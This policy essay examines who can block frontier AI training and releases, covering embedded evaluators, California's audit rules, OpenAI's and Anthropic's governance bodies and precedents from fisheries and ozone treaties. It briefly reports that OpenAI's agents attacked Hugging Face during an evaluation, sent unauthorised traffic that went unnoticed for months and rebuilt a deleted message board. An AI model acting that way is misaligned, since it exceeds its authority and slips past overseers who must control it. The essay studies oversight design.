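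Each of these choices is easy to defend on its own, since an evaluator that companies refuse to admit learns nothing, and leaving out a weak claim is ordinary good practice. But an evaluator with no reason to please the companies might have included a few more of the weak claims, and nobody can easily tell how many. This makes Carpenter and Moss's distinction hard to apply from outside.

The investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, shows how much an overseer's tools can depend on the developer. OpenAI's agents carried out the attack during an evaluation. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit spent six days on site at OpenAI. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.

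The investigators had too much material to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged had much worse judgement than human researchers. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the work used about $400,000 in credits, which OpenAI provided free. The model they used came from the same family as one that took part in the attack, according to a copy of the article on the California State Senate's website. Like the FAA, the investigators had too few people to check everything, and they had to rely on a tool the developer had made. If models in one family share a blind spot, the agents might overlook the behaviour the investigators wanted to find.

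### Whom the assessors may talk to

OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" in September 2026. In November the company named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its first group of embedded assessors, who work inside the company for a time. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they would see some unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems.

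The terms give OpenAI considerable control. In many cases it approves each member of the assessor's team, Mother Jones reports, and it can withhold information from Apollo because of security risks, intellectual property or technical difficulty. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo's staff, the staff must involve the company before any substantive conversation. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety research group, as saying no assessor can read the company's internal messages.

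An assessor who can speak freely only to approved staff may never meet the engineer who noticed something odd. The FAA had a similar problem with Boeing. The people who could have told the agency about the ten-second test were Boeing employees, and it didn't know whom to ask.

The length of the visits may matter too. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project, and Apollo's will last four months. Short visits make it harder for assessors to befriend the people they assess, but also harder to learn where to look for problems. Goodfire, by contrast, will help debug models during training, and the "primary audience" for its work is OpenAI's researchers, so it will partly be assessing models it helped to improve.

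OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also lists disclosures of conflicts, cooling-off periods and a process for resolving disputes among its protocols. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), welcomes the programme as a voluntary step with credible partners, but thinks it falls short of Altman's promise. Both points seem right, since no law obliged OpenAI to admit anyone and it could therefore set the terms.

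### What California's advisers recommend

California began regulating AI auditors in September 2026. Its new laws bar anyone from auditing an AI system for compliance with state law if a financial, employment or other interest would impair their objectivity. Auditors can't evaluate their own earlier work or staff an audit with anyone who had material responsibility for its subject at the company in the previous 12 months, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. But the laws don't require developers to be audited.

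In November the state published an 85-page report with stronger proposals. The Government Operations Agency developed it after consulting four outside experts, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The report recommends compulsory independent testing during training, development and deployment, and a state power to order emergency shutdowns. Its proposals are also meant to make audits accurate and not "regulatory theater", as the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026) puts it.

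Two of the proposals deal directly with soft pressure. The state would license auditors and could revoke the licence of any that lacked independence or expertise. It would also consider having officials assign evaluations, so that companies no longer chose who examined them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, bond sellers could shop for the agency that gave the best rating, and Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists fears that AI companies could do the same when choosing evaluators. She would have companies and governments pay evaluators from a common fund, an idea that Anthropic has endorsed. Hassabis's proposed standards body, which industry would mostly fund, would need similar protection.

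Assigning evaluators by lot can make a dangerous model much less likely to pass. Suppose five evaluators are available. One approves everything, and each of the other four wrongly approves a dangerous model 5 percent of the time. If the developer chooses, it will pick the lenient one, and the dangerous model will always pass. If officials choose one at random, the model passes 24 percent of the time. If they choose two at random and both must approve, it passes only about 2 percent of the time, provided the evaluators' errors are independent.

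Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when they undergo an assessment only to satisfy the law, and that assessors then find it harder to get support for deeper changes. If audits were compulsory in a joint project, its engineers might likewise learn which arguments the board accepts and stop looking for other dangers.

### Which remedies would work in a joint project

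California's remedies depend on the state being separate from the companies. In a joint project, the governments would own the developer, so if they chose the evaluator, they would be choosing who checks their own project. The safety board would need to assign evaluators itself, preferably by lot.

| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Complication in a joint project |
|---|---|---|
| Officials assign evaluators | Developers choose lenient ones | The officials' governments own the developer |
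| The state can revoke licences | Evaluators lack independence or skill | Governments could punish a strict evaluator |
| A common fund pays evaluators | Evaluators depend on their clients' money | The board would still use the project's computers |
| Cooling-off periods | Staff judge their own work or former colleagues | Few qualified people work anywhere else |
| Legal protection for whistleblowers | Developers control information | Secrecy laws may stop staff from speaking |

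Money is probably the easiest problem to solve. The annual budget of €100 million suggested earlier would pay for well over 200 investigations if each cost as much as the credits METR used. The project would still own the machines on which the board ran its tests, so the treaty should also guarantee the board some computing power that the project's managers couldn't take back before a difficult vote.

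Finding independent staff would be much harder. Suppose 500 people in the member countries have trained frontier models and the project employs 400 of them. A board that needs 50 of these people would have to recruit half of the rest. Under a 12-month cooling-off period, people who left the project would lose some of their knowledge before they could examine its models. The period might also be too short, because a model trained a year after they left could still use methods they had helped to invent.

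Unlike a cooling-off period before joining, Japan's rule against returning to the promoters addresses future jobs. An AI board could hire people from the project but forbid them to go back for, say, five years. This would deter some candidates, particularly if the project had a monopoly on advanced AI and they had nowhere else to practise their profession. Higher pay would help a little, as would hiring from organisations such as METR and the national AI institutes, whose staff have learned to study models without building them.

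The board could also have some people work closely with the developers and others keep their distance. Some of its staff would work beside the engineers, read their messages and find out what worried them, then move to other work after a year or two. The five members would read the staff's findings and vote, and would have little social contact with the project. The members would miss some of the detail, but they would find it easier to refuse the engineers if they hadn't spent months with them.

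The board would need a right of access from the beginning. The treaty could let the board's staff talk to any employee without telling managers, and require the project to explain why it withheld any document. Jefferson Public Radio reports that California's advisers would extend whistleblower protections to contractors and former employees. Security rules in a joint project might make it a crime to discuss a model with outsiders, so the treaty should make clear that employees may discuss models with the board.

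### Would a second board help?

Another possible remedy is to have a second board review the first one's approvals. A dangerous training run could then no longer go ahead just because the engineers had won over one member whose vote decided the outcome. How much this helps depends on where the second board gets its evidence.

In this example, two boards each need four votes out of five, as the earlier board did, and their members each err independently 20 percent of the time. The 10 percent blind spot now comes from the evidence, which leaves out the result that matters, so everyone who relies on it votes to approve a dangerous model.

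| Arrangement | Dangerous model passes | Safe model blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One board | 10.6% | 26.3% |
| Two boards, same evidence | 10.0% | 45.6% |
| Two boards, separately gathered evidence | 1.1% | 45.6% |

Adding a second board that reads the same safety case reduces the risk by barely half a percentage point, while the project loses many more safe runs. If the second board instead reviews separately gathered evidence, the risk falls by about nine tenths. Most of this benefit would disappear if the same engineers withheld the same result from both boards.

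More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators proposed something similar in a September 2026 letter. Jefferson Public Radio reports that they want companies to give several evaluation groups the same access as the companies' own safety employees. In a joint project, a second board could hire from different countries, run its own tests and choose which engineers to interview. To avoid holding up too many safe runs, the drafters could require the second board's approval only for the largest increases in computing power, where a missed danger would do the most harm.

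The second board should probably not see the first board's conclusion until it has written its own. Most foreign regulators accepted the 737 MAX knowing that the FAA had already approved it, and a board that knows its colleagues are satisfied has less reason to keep looking for something they missed.

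## What safety committees and trusts at AI companies have stopped

Public regulators oversaw Boeing and TEPCO. At the leading AI developers, the nearest equivalent of a safety board is a body the company set up itself, either a committee of directors or a trust that chooses some of the directors. So far, only these bodies have formal authority over safety inside a frontier developer. They depend on owners, staff and executives who may want to go ahead with the next model, much as a joint project's board would depend on governments.

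### The dismissal of Sam Altman

Before OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the directors of its non-profit parent controlled its business. They had no duty to increase profits for investors, and they could dismiss the chief executive. In November 2023 they dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had lost their confidence. According to Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*, he was back five days later, after a pressure campaign by Microsoft (OpenAI's main investor), venture capitalists and OpenAI's staff. Most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

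Nobody could legally overrule those directors. But nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft (Gioino 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*). If they had gone, the board would have been left with a company that had hardly anyone to build or study its models, and the same people would have continued the work at Microsoft, where the board had no authority.

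OpenAI's directors removed Altman but never refused a training run or a release, so the episode is weaker evidence about safety decisions than it first appears. It is also unclear how much safety had to do with his removal. Gioino writes that safety concerns were reportedly part of the reason. But the law firm WilmerHale reviewed the episode, and OpenAI said in its March 2024 summary of the findings that worries about product safety or the pace of development hadn't caused the decision. The directors explained very little in public, so staff had little to weigh against their loyalty to Altman and the value of their own shares. A board that blocked one model and published its reasons might have kept more of the staff on its side.

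Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School compare OpenAI with Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream company in 2000, it accepted a group of independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors announced that they wouldn't renew the Israeli licensee's licence. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, seven American states sold pension holdings in Unilever, and its market value fell by between $20 billion and $26 billion over the next few months. In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls.

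Fried thinks OpenAI's directors also achieved the opposite of what they wanted. He told Gioino that Altman is still there, while the board members who cared about safety and several leading researchers who shared their concerns have left. Two cases are too few to show that such bodies generally fail, and nobody knows how OpenAI would have developed if the directors had not fired Altman. But in both cases the directors had the legal power to say no and could not withstand the other side's response.

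A joint project's engineers could make the same threat only if they could build frontier models elsewhere. Under a worldwide monopoly like MAGIC, they would have no lawful alternative. If the project competed with private companies, it might lose much of its workforce to them when its safety board refused a training run the engineers wanted. The board would be in a stronger position if each refusal covered only one run and the engineers had other work meanwhile, such as redesigning the tests that worried some of them.

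### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, with Altman as a member. He left that September, when the company turned it into an independent board committee led by Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University. Managers brief the committee on safety tests before major releases. Together with the full board, it can delay a release until managers have dealt with its concerns.

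OpenAI's 2025 restructuring moved the committee to the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. The business became a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. The Foundation appoints all the corporation's directors.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, set conditions before allowing OpenAI's restructuring. OpenAI's safety committee can require extra safeguards or halt a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit it. The committee's chair sits on the Foundation's board, not the company's, but can observe the company's board meetings. When deciding questions of safety or security, the company's directors must consider the mission and disregard shareholders' financial interests.

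On paper this is a fairly strong power. The committee can act on its own judgement, whereas under one of the enforcement options Anthropic offered legislators, an agency would have to wait for a specific violation. But the explicit power to halt applies to releases, and many of the dangers Hastings-Woodhouse describes arise earlier, during training or when staff start using the model. To stop a training run, the committee would probably have to rely on its general oversight of safety practices or persuade the company's board.

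The committee is also close to the people it oversees. Gioino notes that nearly every director of the Foundation also sits on the company's board. Someone who helped set the company's commercial plans may therefore judge whether those plans are safe. Gioino also writes that Altman selected the current board. Fried expects these directors to do nothing drastic soon, but he worries that their successors might, because the restructuring leaves them no more constrained than the directors were in 2023. An advocate of safety boards could instead worry that nobody will ever use the power.

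It's hard to know whether any of these committees or trusts has stopped anything. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could request delays, but he declined to say whether it had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings were confidential. The committee could have a large effect without ever voting no, since managers who expect a refusal may fix a problem before it meets. It could also be approving everything. Outsiders can't tell which, and neither can the staff or the governments that might want to copy the design.

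OpenAI can't change the conditions without asking the attorneys general, a constraint that a joint project would find hard to reproduce. Fried wouldn't be surprised to see OpenAI ask for changes if its structure made it difficult to sell shares to the public at a reasonable price.

### How Anthropic's trust chooses directors

Anthropic instead has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five members have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says that the share of directors they choose was to grow until it reached a majority. According to Anthropic, the Trust's chair, Buddy Shah, credits former trustees with helping to appoint Jay Kreps and the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings to the board.

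The documents that Anthropic filed in October 2026 for its initial public offering show how the majority works. The trustees hold a single "Class T" share, which they vote as a unit and which pays them nothing. They elect three of the seven directors. Other shareholders elect another three, and the seven founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes in that election. The trustees nominate the seventh director, but can't appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control (Associated Press, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Boston 25 News).

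Because the Trust can elect most of Anthropic's board, the Nasdaq exchange counts Anthropic as a "controlled company", which doesn't need an independent nominating committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic is using this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee. She is a co-founder and the chief executive's sister. The Trust's power to elect most of the board has therefore helped an executive gain a say over the director who gives the Trust its majority.

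The Trust has no direct power over models. If the trustees wanted to stop a training run that the chief executive supported, they couldn't dismiss him themselves under the powers described in the prospectus, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. They would have to persuade or replace the directors they had elected, and their three directors would then need a fourth vote.

If the seventh seat were vacant, or its holder abstained, the board might split three to three. A motion normally needs a majority, so a motion to halt the run would fail and the run would continue. If the company's rules required the board to approve each large run, the same split would stop it. The Trust's influence over a run therefore depends on the seventh director, whom the founders help choose, and on whether a run continues or stops when the board is tied. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at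 Berkeley, told the Associated Press that the trustees can't determine everyday decisions and may be unable to remove a majority of the directors.

Finding and vetting three new directors could take weeks or months, and a training run might finish first. A body that acts only through appointments can influence a company's general direction, but it is poorly suited to an emergency. Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members are Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former official in Trump's White House. That committee could presumably react faster, though anyone from outside the field would find it hard to assess a safety case for a frontier model.

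### Who can abolish the trust

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by lawyers who helped design the Trust, explains that a supermajority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. It says the required supermajority would grow over time because the need for commitment would increase as Anthropic's technology became more powerful.

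Fried approves of this "kill switch". He expects the trustees to drop a plan if investors strongly dislike it, because they want to keep their positions. In June 2026 he told Gioino that this makes Anthropic's arrangement more workable than OpenAI's, though it was still untested.

The same threat weakens the Trust where it matters most for safety. Suppose investors would tolerate any refusal that cost them less than $10 billion and would abolish the Trust over anything more expensive. The trustees could prevent mistakes that cost less than that to prevent, but not the release of a dangerous model worth $50 billion. If they understood their position, they probably wouldn't try, and to outsiders it would look as if they had never seen a reason to object.

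The growing supermajority is a better idea, and a joint project could adopt it. Overriding the board might at first require six of the nine governments, then seven and then eight as models passed agreed capability thresholds. On the invented figures used earlier, moving from six votes to eight lowers the chance of an override after a rival's announcement from 99 percent to 77 percent, which is still high. But governments might accept the stricter rule more readily if it applied only to future models and not to the current run.

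Accounts differ on who could now abolish the Trust. The 2026 filing gives the founders 50.1 percent of the vote on general matters and creates a special class of employee shares that vote only on certain questions. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. He thinks the trustees will run Anthropic once enough founders have left, but calls the Trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". By contrast, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, which examined the company's charter before the share offering, concluded that Anthropic couldn't disempower the Trust while the Trust's special shares existed, a result its writer found surprising enough to call crazy.

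According to Gioino's account in June, investors could overrule the Trust. If Mowshowitz is right, the founders and staff now hold that power, and they may care more about the mission than an investment fund does. But they also build the models, and are no more neutral about whether a model is ready than TEPCO was about its reactors.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, must follow its Oversight Board's decisions about individual posts unless doing so would break the law. Meta chose the board's first co-chairs and funds it through a separate trust. The board publishes its reasons and has repeatedly told Meta to restore posts or take them down.

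Meta's Oversight Board can only recommend changes to Meta's rules, and Meta may decline them, so the board couldn't have stopped the company from ending its American fact-checking programme in 2025. It also has no authority to stop Meta from training or releasing an AI model.

In its most famous case, in May 2021, the board upheld Meta's decision to suspend Donald Trump after the attack on the US Capitol, but objected that an indefinite suspension followed no clear rule. Although the board's ruling was binding, it left the hard decision to Meta, giving it six months to choose a proper penalty. Meta chose a two-year suspension. An AI safety board could easily do something similar by rejecting a safety case as inadequate and leaving the project to decide what would be adequate.

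| Body | Who appoints it | What it can block | Who can overrule or abolish it | What it is known to have stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's non-profit board in 2023 | Its own members | Almost anything, through control of the company | Nobody formally | It dismissed Altman, and reversed this within five days |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The Foundation's board | Releases | The Foundation's board chooses its members; the attorneys general have conditions protecting its role | Its chair declined to say |
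| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Its own trustees | No model directly; it elects directors who can | Accounts differ: shareholders, or founders with employees | Untested by June 2026, according to Fried |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Initially Meta, later the board and its trustees | Meta's decisions on individual posts | Nobody on a post, unless the law forbids compliance | Many content decisions, no AI models |

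Of these bodies, Meta's Oversight Board has the clearest record of overruling its company, but its decisions also cost the company least. Restoring a post costs Meta almost nothing, while cancelling a frontier model could cost a developer billions. Governments should therefore be careful about treating Meta's compliance as a sign that they would obey an AI board. Its compliance does show that a company can operate under binding decisions and published reasons, at least on a small scale.

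### Who ordered the stops of 2026

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would start pre-training its next frontier model in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company wanted to protect its model weights better and improve its models' alignment with human values. Amodei said that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the delay. Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work, and it had found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

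A six-week delay matters in this industry. Amodei put the gap between American and Chinese models at six to twelve months, so the delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of the American lead if Chinese developers kept going and other American companies also waited. But other American companies didn't have to wait, and American companies are often only a few months apart.

Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before a newly trained frontier model can help develop its successor, according to Qatar Day's *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training to Strengthen Safety Measures* (2026). This adds a check at internal deployment, which most published powers to block a model, including that of OpenAI's committee, don't clearly cover. The training delay depends partly on evidence, since Amodei said it could run past January if the safeguards weren't good enough. The 14-day wait ends automatically,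 so it helps only if somebody uses the time to look for problems and can extend it after finding one.

Amodei presented the delay as the company's decision, and Mathur describes no order from the Trust or the board's safety committee. The episode is decent evidence that a chief executive in a race will sometimes accept a delay that hurts the company. That counts a little against the commitment argument that people in charge will find caution less attractive once rivals are close. It is weaker evidence about independent bodies, because an executive who can delay a run can also restart it, whereas a board's refusal is supposed to hold even after the executive changes his mind.

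The delay also seems to go further than the share-offering documents did a month earlier. Mowshowitz took those to mean that Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators on its own, but would take other steps to slow down only if they applied to the whole industry. In the filing, Anthropic also warned investors that its public purpose might lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, according to NDTV Profit.

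OpenAI also paused training during 2026 and shelved a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic paused some of its training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise. If executives ordered these stops, they show what managers do when a danger is visible and the company's reputation is at risk. A stop that a committee forced against the executives' wishes would be much better evidence for giving an independent board blocking power. Altman's dismissal is still the best-known clash between such a body and the management of an AI company, and it wasn't about a particular model.

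In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause if its safeguards weren't ready. The pledge had been part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards the company will require as models become more capable. Under earlier versions of the policy, the board approved changes after consulting the Trust. The trustees could object, but they would have had to persuade enough directors to block the change.

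In February Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, and in November it delayed a training run. This shows that a company can stop without a pledge. The pledge would have been most useful if executives later wanted to go ahead, but they were able to remove it beforehand.

In the November post, Amodei called for compulsory tests by government agencies or licensed outside organisations, and for regulators who could block internal training and deployment as well as commercial releases. The power he described in June covered only releases, so the November proposal brings his position closer to Hastings-Woodhouse's.

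### Company policies rarely say who has the veto

A company could state in its published safety framework who can stop a model. In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study by researchers at the non-profit SaferAI, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. Anthropic received its score before it dropped the pledge to pause.

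The frameworks did little better on governance, with a median score of 20 percent. This part covers who makes decisions, who challenges them and how the board oversees both. Most companies used phrases like "may consider" for serious steps such as pausing development, and often left unclear who had the final decision or a veto. Independent oversight was largely absent. More than half of the companies had no executive risk officer in their frameworks, and only Anthropic described a similar position in detail. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit.

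These scores measure what companies have written down. A company might have a strict committee despite a vague framework, or might ignore a detailed framework. But without a written rule, an engineer who objects when a manager wants to go ahead has very little to cite.

Governance was also the area in which companies could improve most by copying one another. Combining the best practice found at any company on each criterion would give a score of 75 percent for governance, compared with 39 percent for analysing and evaluating risk. The researchers suggest that this is because other industries have already worked out how to organise oversight, while some methods for analysing AI risk don't exist yet. The drafters of a joint project can therefore specify who has the veto, even though they can't yet specify a reliable test for deception.

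In the White House accord of September 2026, AI companies promised a board committee and an auditor, which would fill two of the gaps that the SaferAI researchers found. They wouldn't necessarily fill the gap that matters most here, because even with an active committee and an excellent auditor, a company's chief executive could keep the final decision on every model.

### A power that nobody has tried

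*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) asks every developer to state publicly who inside the company can stop a model, who outside it can, and what happens when AI systems build new ones faster than anyone can check them. The paper calls for each answer to include a named person, a date, a number that others can measure, and a stop that someone has used or tested under independent observation. If nobody has used or tested the stop, the paper asks the company to admit it.

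As of October 2026, no laboratory appeared to have described anyone outside the company who could stop anything. Embedded evaluators can observe, warn and sometimes publish. A government can still intervene, as the United States did with its June 2026 order against Anthropic's models, but the companies had not themselves given any outsider that power.

A supervisor may also fail to use its powers in time. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, which had worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest one. The bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. They therefore propose that an AI supervisor record and review its own decisions not to act. They also think it is more informative to count the decisions that changed after a challenge than to count stops, because many stops could mean either a watchful supervisor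 or careless engineers. OpenAI's committee could publish the number of changed decisions without revealing anything about its models.

The July attack on Hugging Face shows that a power to stop work can also fail because nobody recognises the problem in time. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, who draw on an account by a scientific panel set up by the United Nations, OpenAI's engineers saw some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May but didn't understand its wider significance until an audit in July. For about two months, even a committee with perfect legal powers would have had no reason to use them. OpenAI later rebuilt the service involved and erased the agents' message board, but the agents set up a replacement within days of evaluations resuming. The company had interrupted the behaviour without removing its cause, which suggests that a safety board needs control over restarts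 at least as much as over halts.

Rosenbacke and colleagues also propose that each developer publish how long it took to build a model and how long an independent team took to check it, along with a rule stating which checks must finish before the next step. Under this rule, a project couldn't start a training run with ten times the computing power while serious questions about the current model remained open. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a simple version with a fixed length. A rule about finished checks is stricter, but the engineers would have an incentive to argue that every check had finished.

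A developer can leave a contract that lets an outsider stop it, and would be most tempted to leave just before an expensive refusal. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept this and think lasting oversight will need a law. They also concede that none of the theories they draw on shows that the measures they propose would work. Three of the four disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have an interest in companies keeping more records.

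Testing whether the board can stop a training run is still a good idea, and a joint project could do it cheaply. Twice a year, the board might order an unannounced halt to a small run while observers from several member countries timed how long the machines took to stop. If the order reached the datacentre in ten minutes but the operators spent nine hours asking their own government for permission, the other members would find out about that delay before they needed to stop a dangerous run.

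### When the owners are governments

The company bodies ultimately depend on people with a stake in the company. At OpenAI in 2023 those were investors and staff. At Anthropic they are the founders, perhaps with the employees, and at Ben & Jerry's it was the owner, Unilever. A joint project's owners would be its member governments, which would be harder to resist in some respects because they could change the law or refuse board members security clearances. Unilever could do neither, though it could sell its ice cream business once the directors became too expensive.

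Governments would also have reasons for caution that investors lack, because they answer to voters. The nine owners might restrain one another too. Germany and Japan, for example, could protect a strong board by stopping the United States from rewriting the board's mandate, if the treaty required their consent to change it.

The larger difference is that companies answer to outside authorities. OpenAI has to ask two attorneys general before it changes its committee's role, and Anthropic has to describe its Trust accurately to investors or they could sue. Boston 25 News quotes Gadinis as saying that the pressure to be transparent could be as powerful as anything in Anthropic's structure. Nine sovereign states would have no attorney general supervising them and wouldn't have to publish a prospectus. They could agree to weaken the board, and the public might not find out for years.

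The treaty could create a substitute by requiring the consent of a party that doesn't own the project before the governments could reduce the board's powers. The scientific academies that propose the board's members could fill this role, though many depend on the same governments for money. Countries outside the project would share the danger but not the profits, so Brazil might protect the board's mandate better than any of the nine owners. But Brazil might also use its consent to bargain for access to the models, and the owners would have to let it in.

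## Whether governments use blocking power for safety

The governments that owned a joint project could follow their experts' advice or ignore it. Supporters of a council expect ministers to take the advice seriously, because voters can punish them for an accident as well as for a delay. Governments have made similar choices about fishing and industrial chemicals for decades. In June 2026, the United States used its export laws to restrict two AI models.

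### How far fishing quotas exceed the advice

The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), a scientific body, recommends each year how much fishers can safely take from each stock in the north-east Atlantic. EU ministers then set the legal limits. Both figures are in tonnes, so it's unusually easy to measure how far ministers depart from the advice.

In *Landing the Blame* (2016), Griffin Carpenter and colleagues compared the catch limits ministers set from 2001 to 2015 with the scientific advice. Ministers set about seven in ten limits above the advice, and exceeded it by 20 percent on average. Denmark and the United Kingdom gained the most extra fish in tonnes, while Spain and Portugal gained the most in percentage terms. The average excess fell from 33 percent to 7 percent over the period, but the share of limits above the advice didn't fall in the same way.

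These percentages don't transfer directly to AI, because a quota can be slightly too high but a training run either goes ahead or doesn't. Exceeding a risk limit of 1 in 10,000 by 7 percent would hardly matter, whereas overruling seven refusals in ten would leave a safety board with little power. Ministers allowed some cod to be caught in the Celtic Sea even when ICES advised catching none, so a flat refusal doesn't always stop them, though it might make them hesitate more than a few hundred tonnes of fish would. They had a decent reason, since boats fishing for other species catch cod by accident and a limit of zero could close the whole fishery. A government that wanted a training run would probably also have a decent reason to overrule the board.

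A 2013 EU law required ministers to bring fishing down to sustainable rates by 2020, and this seems to have helped. The European Commission counted only five catch limits that met the standard in 2009, but 62 of the 78 it assessed for 2020. Britain has negotiated many of its limits jointly with the EU since leaving the bloc. Cefas, the British government's fisheries laboratory, found that fewer than half of the limits Britain agreed for 2024 were consistent with scientific advice.

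For 2026, ICES advised a mackerel catch of about 174,000 tonnes, 70 percent less than it had advised for 2025. Britain, Norway, Iceland and the Faroe Islands agreed on about 299,000 tonnes, which was a cut of nearly half but still about 70 percent above the advice. In earlier years, governments around the north-east Atlantic had often accepted the scientists' total and then claimed shares that added up to more. Members of a joint AI project could similarly all accept the limit on risk but each want an exception for the training run that would benefit it most.

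The worst case was Atlantic bluefin tuna. Fishing nations set its quotas through the International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas. For 2007 they allowed 29,500 tonnes from the eastern stock, about twice what their scientists advised. For 2009 they allowed 22,000 tonnes, although the scientists advised between 8,500 and 15,000. Many boats also ignored the quotas, and the scientists estimated the real 2007 catch at about 61,000 tonnes.

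The governments then corrected themselves fairly quickly. They cut the quota to 13,500 tonnes for 2010, within the scientists' range, while Monaco was campaigning for a ban on international trade in the fish. The proposal failed, but the quotas stayed low and the stock recovered, probably with help from several good breeding years. In 2022 the governments adopted a formula that turns survey data into a quota, which left them less to bargain over each year. This resembles the arrangement in the third view, in which governments set the standard beforehand and experts apply it. But the correction came after years of bad decisions, and people might not survive a similar period with AI.

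### Why governments followed the experts on ozone

In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to restrict chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light. The main ones were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and aerosol sprays. Expert panels report to the governments at least every four years on the science and on possible substitutes. The governments first agreed to halve their use of CFCs, then in 1990 to end it by 2000, and in 1992 the richer countries moved their deadline to 1996. A two-thirds majority can tighten the limits on chemicals already covered, and the new limits also bind the countries that voted against them.

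The same kinds of politicians set fishing quotas, so the difference probably lies in the cost of following the advice. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, expected to sell the substitutes. Rich countries created a fund to pay for the switch in poorer ones. A fishing quota costs particular ports money this year, while part of the benefit goes to other countries' boats several years later.

Restricting CFCs was worthwhile for the United States even if no other country did so. Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) quotes a government estimate that the Montreal Protocol would cost the country $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Acting alone would still have brought benefits of about $1.4 trillion. The host in the earlier example, by contrast, wanted to stop only if its rival stopped too.

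The harm was also easy to picture after British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Governments signed the protocol before researchers had proved what caused the hole, so they did act on uncertain evidence. But they agreed to end the use of CFCs altogether only after they had that proof.

Methyl bromide, a pesticide that the protocol also covers, is a useful comparison because largely the same governments and experts were involved. Rich countries were supposed to stop using it in 2005, but American strawberry and tomato growers said they had no good substitute, and the United States obtained exemptions that year for more than a third of the amount it had used in 1991. The exemptions shrank over the following decade as growers found alternatives.

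Blocking a training run with ten times the computing power looks more like restricting fishing or methyl bromide than restricting CFCs. The host would have no ready substitute for the model and would bear most of the loss from stopping. No photograph could show the public the danger. Ministers would be in danger themselves, which gives them more reason to be careful than a fisheries minister has, but only if they believed the danger was real.

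### The order against Anthropic's models

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of its newest model. Fable 5, the public one, had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer, and the company offered it only to a small group of organisations to use for defending computer systems.

Three days later, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter that it would need a licence to give any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model, inside or outside the country. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so within hours it shut both models down for everyone. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, says the United States had never before enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

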